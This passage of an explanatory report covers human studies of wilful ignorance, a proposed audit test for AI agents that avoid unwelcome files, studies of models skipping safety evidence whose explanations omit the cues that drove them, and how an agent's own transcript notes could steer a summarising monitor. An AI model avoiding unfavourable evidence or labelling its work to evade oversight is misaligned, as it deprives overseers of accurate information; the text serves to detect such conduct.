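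Although the evaluators discounted too little, their expected earnings were slightly higher than under blind choice when approval cost 10 or 40, and slightly lower when it cost 70. The researcher's choice reveals some of what the researcher knows, and at low costs the value of that information outweighed the harm from the bias. The researchers gained at costs of 40 and 70, although a fully rational evaluator would have left them worse off at 70.

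The experiment is small, and practice may account for some of the change because the blind half came first in every session. It supports the third premise for people playing a simple game whose rules they had just read. An inspector who receives an agent's brief has a harder task, because nobody has explained how the agent chose.

### Choosing not to know

The sender in these games wants to influence someone else, but people also avoid information for their own comfort. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had each participant choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Taking the $6 left another person with $1 instead of $5, and when participants knew this, 74% took the $5. In a second version, participants didn't know whether the $6 option would hurt the other person or be best for both, but they could click to find out for free. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful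 Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44% did not click. When the $6 option did hurt the other person, only 37% took the $5.

The overall share of fair choices fell by half when people could avoid learning the facts. If only selfish people, who had no use for the answer, had chosen not to click, that share would not have changed. So some people who would have been fair if they had known the facts were selfish when they could avoid them.

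Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that having to click discouraged people from getting the information. They replaced the click with two folders that took equal effort to open, one with the information and one without. Even so, 53% of participants chose not to know, and the share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. The study had only 54 participants, but across 14 later studies Grossman and Hua count 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) who stayed ignorant, with rates ranging from 16% to 73%. In one experiment, the rate dropped sharply when people had to make an active choice, and further when the information appeared by default. Grossman and Hua also warn that inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable part of what looks like deliberate ignorance.

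The same caution applies even more to AI agents. Theories of human avoidance explain it by guilt and the wish to look fair to oneself or others. An evaluator cannot assume that a language model has such motives, and so must test its behaviour.

### A test for avoidance

An agent cannot react to text it has never seen. If it avoids a report because of the contents, it must be reacting to something that hints at them, such as the file name, folder, preview or author's name. An auditor can test for this by keeping the contents the same, changing the hint, and comparing how often the agent opens the report.

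Moradi and Nesterov (2017) made a similar change in an experiment with people. They varied whether participants saw their own payoff before or after deciding whether to look at the other person's.

For the packing machine, the test could work like this:

1. Write a report that fits two different names. If the machine failed a test in the morning and passed a second one in the afternoon, both "Packing machine, failed test" and "Packing machine, passed test" are accurate.
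2. Give the agent the same neutral task in every run, which is to judge whether the machine is safe. In half of the runs, mention that the company hopes for approval.
3. In each run, assign one of the two names at random, and put the file at a random place in the list.
4. Use the reading log to find out whether the agent opened the file.

Comparing the two names is not enough. An agent that looks for dangers has a good reason to open "failed test" first, and an agent that looks for certificates has a good reason to open "passed test". The evidence of avoidance is a change in that preference when the agent has a reason to want one answer. With invented results:

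| | Opened "passed test" | Opened "failed test" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the company's hopes | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Company hopes for approval | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

Mentioning the company's hopes shifted the agent's preference 25 points away from the bad news. With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the margin of error on that figure is about 18 points, so detecting a smaller effect would take many more runs. Each run should contain only one such file, so that the agent is less likely to suspect a test.

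The auditor can apply the same method inside a file. They can give the agent two versions of a report that differ only in the first line, one reassuring and one worrying, and use the log to check whether the agent reads further after the reassuring line.

A positive result would show that the agent's choice of what to read depends on which conclusion the evidence is likely to support. It would not show that the agent was trying to stay ignorant, since it may have taken the company's hopes as a hint about which evidence to collect. The harm to the inspector is the same in both cases, but clearer instructions might fix the problem if the agent was following a perceived hint.

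### What experiments on AI models have found

The closest experiment so far is *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), which put four models in charge of launching a product, such as a fraud detector or a hospital system. Before launching, the model could inspect safety evidence or skip it. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch earned nothing. Tafveez varied the penalty for inspecting the evidence, the chance and severity of a problem, and how the prompt presented the evidence.

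Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. The severity of the possible problem mattered most. The models inspected more often when the possible problem was more serious, which is the opposite of avoidance. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the problem was negligible and in 89% when it was serious.

A second experiment, on 50 scenarios, separated the effect of losing points for looking from the effect of a duty to fix any problem found. All four models always looked when there was neither a deduction nor a duty. Deducting 60 points cut the inspection rate to 18% for o3, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, and 72% for Opus. The duty alone had little effect, lowering the rate to 86% for o3 and 96% for Sonnet. When looking already meant a large deduction, adding the duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus look more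 often.

Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly avoiding cost rather than knowledge. But when looking could also lead to delay or cancellation, o3 inspected free evidence in only 40% of scenarios. Tafveez attributes this to the threat to the payoff rather than the duty that knowledge creates. An inspector might find that distinction unconvincing, because a company that avoids looking because it might have to cancel is a standard example of strategic ignorance. However, o3 is an old model, and the scenarios came partly from cases that were already known to be sensitive to presentation.

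The experiment also shows why an evaluator should not settle the matter by asking the model. Another model sorted the four models' explanations for skipping, and it labelled at least 99% as expected-value calculations and none as strategic ignorance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sorting rules gave the expected-value label priority whenever an explanation compared costs and benefits, and every prompt supplied the numbers to compare.

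The models' choices did not follow such calculations closely. Suppose inspecting deducts 30 points and any problem would make the launch fail. With a 10% chance of a problem, skipping is worth 75 points and inspecting 60. With a 70% chance, skipping is worth −75 and inspecting 0, so the decision should reverse. Across all scenarios, raising the chance from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate by no more than 21 percentage points for any model. Some of this insensitivity is reasonable, since a negligible problem would not make a launch fail. But when Tafveez raised the probability in cases that Sonnet had skipped, Sonnet mentioned the change in more than 90% of its new explanations yet changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

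The opposite mismatch, in which a cue changes what a model reads but doesn't appear in its explanation, is more troubling for anyone who uses explanations to detect avoidance. Tafveez took cases that the models had skipped and changed only the presentation, so that the prompt offered a named report to look for instead of scattered records. This reversed 48–80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but only 20–68% of the explanations mentioned the new presentation.

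These results do not establish how an agent behaves in an archive or whether AI agents avoid unwelcome files. The models made a single choice, with the costs and probabilities spelled out, and did not have to notice that something was missing. Tafveez also varied how serious a problem might be, not whether a particular file looked like good or bad news.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many omissions. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, the solution was available through a command. In 97.5% of its runs, gpt-oss-120b saw help text describing this command as one that "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in 0.5% of runs. On a set of command-line tasks, three models came across the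 solution in 79–81% of runs and opened or used it in 37–50%.

Nothing in this information was unfavorable to the agents. Some may have ignored it because using it looked like cheating, which the experiment did not test. But gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often when it was allowed to reason more (37% of runs on the command-line tasks, compared with 11%), and less often when it had a dedicated editing tool. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with such tools fall back on learned routines. If an agent can overlook the answer to its own task, its failure to open an injury report is poor evidence that it had a motive for avoiding the report.

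### Evaluators who hand the reading to an agent

The transcript of an agent's run can be several million tokens long, too long for an evaluator to read, so the evaluator may give it to a second agent and read only that agent's summary. The second agent then decides what the evaluator learns, so the first premise of the argument also applies to the second agent.

Recall rates at the two levels multiply, as they do across the stages of a legal review. If the reading agent sees 80% of the passages that should change the verdict and recognises half of those as important, only 40% reach the evaluator. Engländer and colleagues measured similar rates on command-line tasks, but those agents were doing the tasks themselves, and a reader told to look for problems might do better. The evaluator also faces Dye's problem twice. If the summary does not mention a crushed hand, the first agent may never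 have opened the report, or the second agent may have skipped the part of the transcript where it did.

The cues in a transcript are also less trustworthy than those in an archive, where clerks with no interest in the audit wrote most of the file names. The agent under evaluation wrote the transcript's headings, progress notes and closing summary. If it noted "all packing machine reports checked, nothing serious", a reading agent short of tokens has a reason to move on. Even an honest mistake in the note may keep the evaluator from reading the passage that contradicts it. An agent that wanted to evade oversight could use the same weakness, so reviewers should not rely on the agent's own labels to choose what to read.

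An evaluator can check the reading agent like any other agent that searches a large input, by logging what it reads and reviewing a random sample of the passages it skipped. Engländer and colleagues found that telling agents to investigate every file they discovered worked better than generally encouraging them to be curious. Similar instructions may help an agent that reads transcripts.

The cue test works here as well, and it takes less work than in the archive because the transcript already exists. The evaluator runs the reading agent several times on the original transcript and several times on a copy that omits the first agent's notes and summary but keeps the tool calls and their results unchanged. If the verdict is consistently harsher on the copy, the first agent's description of its work has been influencing the verdict.
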